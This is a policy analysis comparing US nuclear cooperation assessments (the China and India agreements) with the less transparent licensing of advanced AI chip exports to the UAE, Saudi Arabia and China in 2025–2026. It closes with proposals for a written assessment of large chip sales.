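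In December 1985 Congress approved the agreement, but barred export licences until the President had certified that:

- arrangements with China would effectively ensure that it used American exports only for peaceful purposes;
- China had provided more information about its non-proliferation policies, and nothing in it required the United States to stop nuclear exports;
- a promise to consider Chinese requests to reprocess or enrich "favorably" would not prejudice the American decision.

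The President also had to report on China's policies and practices, and then wait for 30 days of continuous session.

The last certification dealt with a question that the agency had already answered in its statement, which interpreted the agreement to mean that China could not reprocess or enrich "in the face of U.S. objection". Congress did not rely on that interpretation and made the President certify the point himself.

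Reagan never issued the certifications. After China's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added another condition. President Clinton issued the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement became usable that March, almost 13 years after Congress received it. By then China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, pledged not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards, and agreed to cancel the transfer of a uranium conversion plant to Iran.

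China had other reasons for these steps, and the Tiananmen sanctions explain part of the delay. Still, the conditions gave American negotiators something to offer, and in 1997 the two governments discussed making the certification the centrepiece of a summit. The favourable statement played little part in these events. Congress delayed the agreement because it considered the executive branch's assurances insufficient.

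### China: the warnings of 2015 and the restrictions of 2018

The 1985 agreement was due to expire in December 2015. In April, President Obama sent Congress a 30-year replacement with two classified annexes, according to the Congressional Record's *Message from the President of the United States* (2015). The Director of National Intelligence provided a separate addendum on China's export controls.

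In the new public statement, the State Department said that China was strengthening its military partly by acquiring foreign technology and integrating its civilian and military industries, which called for "close scrutiny of all end users of U.S. technology". It also said that China's construction of more reactors in Pakistan was inconsistent with its Nuclear Suppliers Group commitments, and that Chinese companies and individuals were still a significant proliferation concern.

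Westinghouse was supplying China with AP1000 reactors, which use unusual sealed coolant pumps. In the statement, the State Department raised the concern that China could use these pumps in its naval reactor programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018). Pumps of this kind help to make submarines quieter.

Senators used the statement at a hearing in May 2015, a day after a classified briefing. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, quoted its warnings on military modernisation, Pakistan and Chinese companies, according to the committee's transcript, *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China* (2015). Senator Robert Menendez noted that an American company, Curtiss-Wright, made pumps for US nuclear submarines and a larger version for the AP1000, and asked whether China could reverse-engineer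 them, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Senators Say China Diverted U.S. Nuclear Technology to Submarines*.

The administration relied mainly on the agreement's terms and the benefits of cooperation. In written testimony, Countryman (2015), an assistant secretary of state, cited China's promise not to use anything transferred for any military purpose. Klotz (2015) wrote in *Statement of Lt. Gen. Frank G. Klotz, USAF (Ret.)*, for a House hearing that July, that the Energy Department "strongly supports" the agreement. Henry Sokolski, director of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, submitted a brief to the same hearing, *US-China Civilian Nuclear Cooperative (123) Agreement* (2015). He claimed that China had already diverted American nuclear technology to its submarine programme.

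Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution against the agreement with China, but the Senate did not act on it, and the agreement entered into force in October 2015. Corker had thanked the administration for making the agreement expire after 30 years, a change his committee had sought in 2014 and secured before it received the statement.

Three years later, the Energy Department announced new restrictions to prevent what it called China's "illegal diversion" of civil nuclear technology (*DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China's Illegal Diversion*, 2018). Officials now presume approval for some requests and refusal for others, but they can depart from either presumption after studying the risk. The table compares the 2015 position with the new policy, as the Congressional Research Service and Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation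 with China* (2018) describes it.

| Subject | Position in 2015 | Policy from October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AP1000 reactors | The State Department warned that China could use the pumps in naval reactors | Presumed approval for projects already under way, if checks on the end user find nothing adverse |
| Chinese recipients | The State Department called for close scrutiny of all of them | Presumed refusal for the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Corporation and related companies |
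| Reactor technology | Beijing gave assurances of peaceful use before transfers | Presumed refusal for most new transfers after 1 January 2018 |
| Nuclear material | The agreement allowed enrichment below 20% and reprocessing, under conditions | Presumed approval, except for China General Nuclear |

In 2015 the State Department had identified the kind of risk behind the 2018 restrictions, that American civil technology would strengthen China's military. Officials spoke of reactors for disputed islands in the South China Sea, floating power plants and submarine propulsion. Yet the new policy remained favourable to the reactor whose pumps had caused the most concern, probably because its technology was already in China.

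In the 2015 debate, critics also feared that China would take plutonium from American-designed reactors for weapons. The Congressional Research Service thought this unlikely, partly because China already had a military stockpile. The 2018 policy supports that view to some extent, since it left most trade in nuclear material alone.

The judgement that the overall risk was acceptable held up less well. The Energy Department told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that new information had "raised the risk level for these transactions beyond what was evident in 2015". Some of it came from a criminal case. In 2016 the US government indicted China General Nuclear and an engineer for conspiring to help develop nuclear material in China without US authorisation, and the engineer pleaded guilty in January 2017. More came from the intelligence agencies. The defence authorisation law for fiscal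 year 2016 required the Energy Department to consult ODNI on technology transfers to China, and the agencies then devoted more resources to the work.

It is hard to say whether the 2015 statement was based on a misjudgment of the evidence or on less evidence. Officials said in 2018 that China "may" use American technology in naval reactors, a weaker claim than Sokolski's. They did not publish proof that anything supplied under the agreement had reached a submarine. The agreement stayed in force because the government could tighten licensing without ending it.

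### India: the answers that State kept private

India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could not meet all the usual requirements. In December 2006, Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the President waive several of them. The two governments announced an agreed text in July 2007.

Some members thought the text was vague about what would happen if India tested another weapon. In October 2007, the House Foreign Affairs Committee sent the State Department 45 questions. The department answered in a 26-page letter on 16 January 2008 and asked the committee to keep it confidential. Howard Berman, the committee's chairman, released it on 2 September.

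Kessler (2008), in *In Secret Letter, Tough*, a Washington Post report, described two of the main points:

- The United States could end cooperation immediately if it chose to. Klug (2008), in *US would stop nuke trade if India tests bomb*, an Associated Press report, noted that this right applied if India conducted a nuclear test.
- American assurances about fuel supply were a commitment by President Bush and did not bind the United States legally.

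Kessler wrote that the letter appeared to contradict statements by Indian officials. *State Department Answers on India* (2008), an Arms Control Wonk blog post summarising his report, said the secrecy was meant to protect the Indian government. Berman's spokeswoman told the Indian news site Rediff that his committee had agreed to confidentiality only until Congress was about to consider the agreement.

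The timing also mattered outside Congress because the Nuclear Suppliers Group was days from discussing an exemption for India. About 20 governments had already proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft, and the letter showed them that the United States had kept stricter conditions for its own trade than it was asking the group to adopt.

Bush submitted the agreement to Congress on 10 September with classified and unclassified versions of the proliferation statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The law approving it was in place by 8 October, four weeks later. The statement came too late to influence the negotiations or the decision to waive the usual requirements.

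The letter had more influence on the public argument. It was mostly legal interpretation, with no obvious need to protect intelligence sources, and it answered questions that members had chosen. Bush caused a controversy in India when he repeated to Congress that the fuel assurances were not legally binding (Rediff's *N-deal*, 2008). But the disclosure did not stop the agreement, and only another Indian test would show whether the United States would end trade at once.

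The approval law's one lasting effect on other agreements was to create the duty to inform the committees about negotiations. GAO later examined this duty in the Saudi case.

### Has Congress ever blocked an agreement?

In their Congressional Research Service primer, Kerr and Nikitin record no case in which a joint resolution blocking a Section 123 agreement became law. They do not say that this has never happened, and a list of active agreements would not include one that Congress had blocked. But the separate laws they describe, for China, India and Norway, all approved agreements. In 1988 Congress also let through a disputed agreement with Japan, which gave 30 years' advance consent for sending spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing.

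Procedure explains much of this record. Opponents with enough votes to override a veto could still run out of time. The President can take ten days to act on a resolution, so Congress may have to pass it well before the review period ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia* (2008) describes another obstacle. Senate leaders introduced a resolution approving the Russian agreement, although the agreement did not need one. Using the fast-track procedure for that resolution might have prevented the Senate from using it for a disapproval. The number of successful disapprovals is therefore a poor measure of how many members a statement's warnings persuaded.

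The number of disapprovals also leaves out the agreements that Congress never received. Suppose officials consider 30 agreements, drop five because they could not defend them in a statement, and submit the other 25, none of which Congress blocks. Now suppose there is no assessment, officials submit all 30, and Congress still blocks none because a veto is so hard to override. The number of disapprovals is zero in both cases, but in the first the assessment has stopped five weak deals.

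An agreement can stop at this stage, as Turkey's did for years after both governments had signed it. The ban on enrichment in the UAE agreement also dates from this stage. Neither case proves that officials often drop or improve agreements because they will have to write a statement. A deal can also fail over price, politics or the partner's refusal of standard American terms. The text of an agreement with South Africa went to Congress in September 2022, but Kerr and Nikitin do not list the country among those with active agreements, and they do not explain why.

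Finding out how often the statement matters at this stage would require records of abandoned negotiations and early drafts. These are hard to obtain, as GAO's experience with the Saudi audit suggests.

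## What is assessed and published today for AI chip exports

Turkey's nuclear agreement was delayed for years, partly because officials no longer trusted the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement they had written for it. No law requires such a statement for an AI chip deal, so a deal cannot stall for that reason. Deals with the two largest Gulf economies, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are examples of what the US government publishes instead.

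### The United Arab Emirates

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, and the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI and semiconductors. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure agreements from that trip.

Six months later, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorised G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the announcement to 19 November 2025. Because the limit is an "equivalent", the companies could presumably buy a different mix of chips, and the public cannot tell how many chips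 that would be.

The statement has four short paragraphs, with one sentence on security. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approvals.

In July 2026 BIS went much further. The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into a group of close export-control partners and let three sets of buyers receive advanced chips without a licence:

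- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. It also allows direct supply to the UAE's armed forces, whereas a nuclear agreement must prohibit military use of anything supplied.

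Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, but BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications for MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment fund. BIS gave no reason in the rule for favouring MGX. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reposted CNBC story, reported that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule.

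The July rule is the closest thing to a public assessment in the UAE case. BIS based the new treatment on military cooperation against Iran, on trade, and on UAE investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. It also credited the UAE with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

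BIS wrote one paragraph on the risk of diversion. The agency described the UAE as "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and said that an American export control officer works with the authorities there. It did not say how many checks the officer had made, whether any chips had gone missing, or how it would detect remote use by a Chinese company. The State Department's 2009 nuclear statement was about as brief on UAE export controls, but Congress also received a classified annex with it.

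BIS classed the rule as "not significant" for regulatory review. It did not ask for public comments first, and export control law exempts it from doing so. The rule took effect on 10 July, four days before its official publication.

BIS wrote in the explanatory part of the rule that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to keep their status if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by the April 2027 deadline. The regulation itself contains only the expiry date. In the business newsletter EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export control specialists said they had never seen such language and did not know whether incorporating in a US state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. A written assessment would have had to cover what risk American ownership was supposed to reduce.

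The war with Iran has also made physical security a practical concern. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), strikes in March hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE. Nuclear agreements must contain a public guarantee of adequate physical protection. If Commerce set an equivalent requirement for G42's data centres, it did not describe it.

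### Saudi Arabia

The published record on Saudi Arabia is shorter. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI memorandum of understanding during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the visit describes the memorandum in one sentence, as giving Saudi Arabia access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The fact sheet does not include the memorandum's text or explain how the technology is protected.

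The same fact sheet announced that negotiations on the nuclear agreement were complete. The nuclear deal then went to Congress with a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement and classified material. The chip deal was followed within days by the approval for Humain. That approval appeared in the same four paragraphs as G42's and had the same unspecified conditions.

The gap in Saudi export controls that the State Department acknowledged in the nuclear statement also matters for chips, because a country without comprehensive export controls may have little legal power to stop a company from re-exporting servers. Congress received that statement nine months after Commerce approved the Humain sale. Commerce may have known about the gap and compensated for it in Humain's conditions, but neither its press statement nor the White House fact sheet mentions the gap.

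Saudi Arabia has not received a broad exemption like the UAE's. EnterpriseAM wrote in late October 2026 that the UAE had the widest access to American AI chips in the Gulf.

The approved amounts are growing. On 23 November 2026 Commerce announced approval for 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest to QAI, a Qatari state company. The Journal put the value at tens of billions of dollars and compared the order with the 35,000 chips approved for each of the other two countries. It also reported that before 2025 the United States had barred major exports of these chips to the Gulf for fear that they would reach China.

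### Who reviews a deal and what they ask

For an ordinary licence, the State, Defense and Energy Departments can review the application and take a disagreement with Commerce to higher officials. Under the UAE rule, a company that wants to join the licence-free list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to consult the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser and decide. The rule gives Defense and Energy no part in that decision, so they have no formal chance to object.

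BIS has published only a general test for these requests. It considers US national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including "the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record".

Its published conditions for China are more specific. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, replaced a presumption of refusal for some chips with case-by-case review. To benefit from it, an exporter has to show, among other things, that:

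- shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of those to customers in the United States
- making the chips for China will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access

The first two conditions protect American supply and do not address what the buyer will do with the chips. The third is closer to a nuclear safeguard, but the buyer does the checking and no international inspector confirms it.

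The most detailed public terms for data centres are in the remote-access rule of November 2026. The licence requirement begins when a supplier knows that a data centre will sell more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China or other embargoed countries. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

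The supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking about the data centre's customers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects it to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre will not provide the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. A supplier that needs no licence must still tell the buyer that a later change of use could require one.

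According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence if someone else uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, and BIS adds together linked data centres that share workloads. Data centres that already sell such access above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

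These terms also apply to the Gulf deals. BIS wrote in the July rule that a place on the licence-free list does not override its separate controls on end uses and end users, and the remote-access rule is one of those controls. Suppose G42 installed 35,000 chips, each at least as powerful as an H100. The threshold would then be about 2% of them or less (750 divided by 35,000). G42 would need a licence to rent more than that share to a large Chinese technology company, even though it needed none to buy the chips.

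The legal basis for the rule is less secure than its text suggests, because BIS had not previously treated cloud computing as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also lobbied for a law to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule credits Treasury and the National Security Council with helping to write it, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign that the government was split over issuing it. A published assessment might have recorded that disagreement, though the nuclear statements do not have to record dissent.

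### The rules in force in December 2026

An exporter of the most advanced chips now has to check the destination, the buyer and the buyer's customers. The exporter needs a licence to ship to any of the about 40 destinations on the older list, which includes China, Macau and Saudi Arabia, to UAE buyers not on the approved list, or to the five countries that BIS added in November. In those five, US-headquartered recipients are exempt if they report monthly.

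An exporter still needs a licence to supply a company in any other country if the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (Wise, 2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026. The remote-access threshold applies to data centres in every country. Exports to close allies usually need no licence if none of these conditions applies. Bills before Congress could change parts of these rules.

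The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced much of this with a worldwide system. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule aimed to give the most advanced chips to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. It included a programme for approving individual data-centre operators in advance. Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it. The repeal in November 2026 also ended the data-centre programme. The Gulf approvals likewise exchanged access for security measures, but the companies' terms came from private talks with BIS.

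### Why the licences stay confidential

The public knows so little mainly because of a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h). It requires the government to withhold information it receives in connection with a licence application, as well as the licence itself and the decision on it. People cannot obtain this material under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records. The clause protects commercial information, such as customers' names and order sizes, that a competitor could exploit.

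It also covers advisory opinions, which are how companies get onto the UAE's licence-free list. The public will therefore see the name of a newly approved company, but not its request or BIS's answer.

The Secretary of Commerce can release information if doing so is in the national interest. This power would allow announcements like the one on G42 and Humain, although Commerce did not cite it in that announcement. Under this power, the department that approved the sale also chooses what to publish.

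Under a separate exception for Congress, the department must give licence information to the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction if they request it. The committee may disclose what companies submitted in confidence only if the full committee determines that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. GAO can also obtain the records, so it could audit chip licences as it audited the nuclear agreements.

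The House Foreign Affairs Committee used the exception on 19 November 2026, when its Republican chairman published documents on applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Act. Its announcement attributes the release to the chairman's authority and does not mention a committee vote.

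*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) covers approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Reuters could not establish how many of the approved chips reached China. Nvidia said that the licences had "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China.

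For a few months of sales to China, the public now knows the buyers' names, how many chips they requested and how many they got. It does not know how many G42 or Humain originally requested. The China figures became public more than five months after the last approvals they cover, and only because a chairman chose to act. Congress receives a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement whether or not anyone asks for it.

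### Do the AI memoranda have to be public?

A separate law, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. Until recently it covered only legally binding agreements, so governments could avoid it by making a deal non-binding. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is probably the most prominent example.

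Congress closed much of this gap with an amendment that took effect in September 2023 and requires the State Department to report significant non-binding instruments as well. In monthly reports, the department sends Congress the text of each instrument and the legal authority for it, first after signature and again when the instrument takes effect. It must publish most of these instruments within 120 days after they take effect.

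According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a non-binding instrument qualifies if it involves a foreign government, international organisation or other foreign entity and meets one of two conditions. Either it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or senior minority member of one of the two foreign affairs committees has written to the Secretary of State about it. Instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The State Department does not have to publish classified instruments.

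The Saudi AI memorandum appears to qualify. If it is binding, the Act covers it as an agreement. If it is not, the State Department considers whether it matters to relations with another country and whether it interests Congress or the public. The White House called the memorandum "landmark" and listed it among the main achievements of the visit, so the department would struggle to argue that it was minor. The UAE framework of May 2025 appears to qualify for similar reasons, provided that the two governments recorded it in an instrument.

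If the State Department disagreed, a letter from one senior committee member would settle the matter. In April 2025 the leading Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote such a letter asking for the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The department included the diplomatic notes in its report the following month.

The Act does not cover the chip licences, because BIS grants them to exporters under American law. It is less clear whether the Act covers the security terms that BIS worked out with G42 and Humain, because its definition includes instruments with foreign companies. But BIS would probably treat the terms as licence conditions, which the confidentiality clause protects.

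Even full compliance with the Act would provide much less information than a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. The Act requires the text and a description of the legal authority, but not an assessment of risk, and it does not delay the deal. The Congressional Research Service found that, for non-binding instruments, the State Department has relied every time on the same general claim of presidential power over foreign affairs.

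The department has also often missed its deadlines. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) examined 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late at one or both stages, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. In one case, Congress learned of an agreement about five months after it was concluded. GAO estimated from a sample that the department met the publication deadline about 53% of the time overall, with rates of 78% for non-binding instruments and 38% for binding agreements.

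GAO also found that the State Department could not be sure it was learning of every non-binding instrument. Its monthly request told other agencies to reply only if they had one to report, so an agency that didn't reply might have had none or might have forgotten. The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations.

The audit period ended before the Gulf memoranda, so these figures show only how the system usually performs. On the normal timetable, Congress should have received the Saudi memorandum by the end of December 2025, and the public by about March 2026 if it took effect on signature. Checking is laborious because the department posts non-binding texts in monthly compressed files, and GAO found no way to search the department's four web pages by country or subject.

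### The two systems compared

The table sets the requirements for a Section 123 agreement against current practice for a large chip deal like those in the Gulf.

| | Section 123 nuclear agreement | Large AI chip deal |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | The State Department must write a public statement on the legal criteria and the adequacy of controls | Officials review licence applications in confidence. The UAE rule gave brief public reasons; the Humain approval came with a press statement. |
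| Intelligence input | A classified annex, written in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, and a separate addendum on the partner's export controls | Reviewing departments can use intelligence, but no law requires a similar annex or addendum |
| Public text | The agreement and the statement, though side letters can stay secret | Totals and buyers' names for the deals that Commerce announces, and the UAE's approved list. Licences and their conditions are confidential. |
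| Notice to Congress | The President must submit the whole package, and the two foreign affairs committees must hold hearings | No general duty to submit a deal beforehand. Committees can request licence records, and the State Department must report a qualifying memorandum after signature. |
| Waiting period | 30 and then 60 days of continuous session | None. Exports can begin once BIS issues a licence or an exemption takes effect. |

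## What an AI chip assessment would have to contain

By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring notice before some chip exports, but only those to buyers tied to China and other adversaries. Some of the wording would also suit sales to friendly countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

### What Congress and the administration have proposed

The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to the nuclear procedure. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted chip exports to face checks like those on arms sales. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The version he introduced would give committees at least 30 days' notice of certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution in that time (Kasanmascheff,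 *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

Senators from both parties introduced their own version in April. The text, in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), covers buyers in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and buyers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two committees:

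- the application and the proposed licence, with the number of chips, the end user and every condition
- a certification that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the end user does not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern
- certifications that the sale will not harm US defence supply, the US lead in installed computing power, or national security
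- the analyses behind these certifications
- a technical assessment of the effect on American leadership in AI, with an alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence "if applicable"

The end-user certification is as demanding as clause (B) of the nuclear law because it covers future conduct. BIS would also have to certify that the US government has no information suggesting such support, so one credible intelligence report could prevent BIS from honestly certifying this. But the April text does not require BIS to publish any of this.

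The bill then became part of the annual defence bill. A July summary from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists unauthorised remote access among the subjects of the certification. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House later added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres, although the administration had not endorsed the bill.

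On 4 December, Eastland reported that the bill had survived the House-Senate negotiations with minimal changes, but the defence package had not passed. Eastland described the final wording as a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a permanent ban.

The Chip Security Act, also in the defence package, would require evidence rather than an assessment. An August 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required advanced chips to carry a location-verification mechanism before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland said the December version would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

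The administration has considered asking other governments for guarantees. In March 2026, Reuters saw a draft rule under which foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. According to the draft, the United States had already required such assurances from Saudi Arabia. Commerce had not mentioned those assurances when it announced the Humain approval. The draft was not final, and Morrison Foerster does not list the draft's size limits among the changes in the November rule.

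None of these measures would require a public assessment of a large sale to a Gulf company. An assessment of such a sale would have to follow the design of the nuclear law and borrow from the bills where they fit.

### The size that triggers an assessment

The type of nuclear trade determines whether an assessment is required, regardless of how many reactors the partner wants. Size affects only the length of the review, which is shorter for very small reactors.

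Companies buy AI chips in orders of every size, so an assessment needs a numerical trigger. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the thresholds from two earlier schemes:

- The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in a middle-tier country import 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence. Buyers without special approval could have had 50,000 between them in each country, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with the United States.
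- The March 2026 draft proposed a faster process for up to 1,000 of the newer GB300 chips. At 200,000 or more, it would have required investment in American AI infrastructure and talks between governments.

Requiring an assessment for sales of about 25,000 chips or more would have covered the sales to G42 and Humain, of up to 35,000 GB300s each, without covering every mid-sized data centre. A threshold of 100,000 would have excluded both sales, and one of 1,000 would probably have included many routine orders.

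The number of chips is a poor measure of a deal's size because newer chips are much faster. If a GB300 performs two and a half times as many operations a second as an H100, 35,000 GB300s have the computing power of 87,500 H100s. That is more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-tier country without a government agreement. The threshold for requiring an assessment should therefore be an amount of computing power. Officials would have to raise it from time to time, or it would eventually cover ordinary purchases. The April Senate text has a possible model in its procedure for changing chip definitions, which would require BIS to consult two committees at least 30 days in advance and win a majority vote of an interagency export committee.

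Buyers could still stay below any threshold by dividing an order among subsidiaries. The law could prevent that by adding up purchases by companies under common ownership, and all purchases in one country over two years. The law would also have to cover exemptions like the UAE's, because an assessment tied to licence applications would miss them. The April text would create a similar gap by exempting "trusted" American companies from licensing in most countries.

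### Turning the nine criteria into chip conditions

The table adapts each of the nuclear criteria to chips.

| Nuclear criterion | Possible version for chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards last as long as the partner holds the items | The operator lets inspectors check chips against serial numbers for as long as it holds them | Data centres have no equivalent of the IAEA |
| 2. Safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear activities | Inspectors can visit every large data centre in the country | The partner would have to open sites that use no American chips |
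| 3. No explosive or other military use | No use for listed purposes, such as weapons design or cyberattacks | The same chips do civilian and military work |
| 4. US right to demand items back | The United States can demand the chips back or cut off parts, software and new chips | Nobody can take back a model already trained on them |
| 5. No transfer without US consent | No resale, relocation or rental to barred users without US consent | Rental leaves the chips where they are |
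| 6. Adequate physical security | Physical and computer security for the chips and the models stored with them | Publishing the details could help thieves |
| 7. US consent before enrichment or reprocessing | US consent before training models above a set size or linking chips into larger clusters | Someone has to monitor what customers do |
| 8. Approved storage sites for weapons-usable material | Chips stay in data centres that the United States has approved | Operators move and replace equipment often |
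| 9. Conditions follow sensitive technology | Conditions follow models trained for barred users | Anyone holding a copy can send it abroad |

Two of the more ambitious conditions have some precedent. The March draft would have waived the licence requirement for small installations if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped the chips from joining a cluster. The November rule already covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day.

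Criterion 3 is the hardest to adapt. A nuclear agreement can ban every military use because a civilian power programme has little need for any. The United States now allows direct chip sales to the UAE's armed forces, so a ban on all military use would contradict US policy. An assessment would instead need a list of prohibited uses. The Senate text's four categories (military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities) are a starting point, but they concern only adversaries. Congress would have to decide whether a partner's surveillance of its own citizens should be prohibited.

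It also matters whether the partner government gives the guarantees, as in the nuclear system, or only the buyer does. If only G42 or Humain promises not to resell chips, Washington can stop supplying the company but may depend on local courts and police to recover the chips. A government guarantee is stronger if the country has laws to enforce it, but it is doubtful that Saudi Arabia does.

### Who would write it

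The Commerce Department has the licence files and understands the chips, so it is the obvious candidate, but it would be judging sales that it had approved. It also promotes chip exports, and in March it described itself as "committed to promoting secure exports of the American tech stack". Its enforcement work might need scrutiny too. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case moved to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

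Under the nuclear model, the State Department would write the assessment and a technical department would have to concur. That could be the Energy Department, because its laboratories run some of the government's largest computers. Commerce would supply the licence conditions and the results of site visits. State would not be neutral either, since chip deals have become part of presidential visits, but unlike Commerce it would not be assessing its own licences.

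The April Senate text requires BIS to coordinate its submission with the agencies on the export committee and allows for an alternative intelligence assessment. A chip-export assessment could also let any reviewing department attach a dissent.

### The intelligence annex

Counterparts of the classified annex and the intelligence agencies' addendum would both be useful for chips, but they would cover companies rather than governments. A country has one nuclear programme, while a data centre may have hundreds of customers, whose owners can change between the assessment and the delivery.

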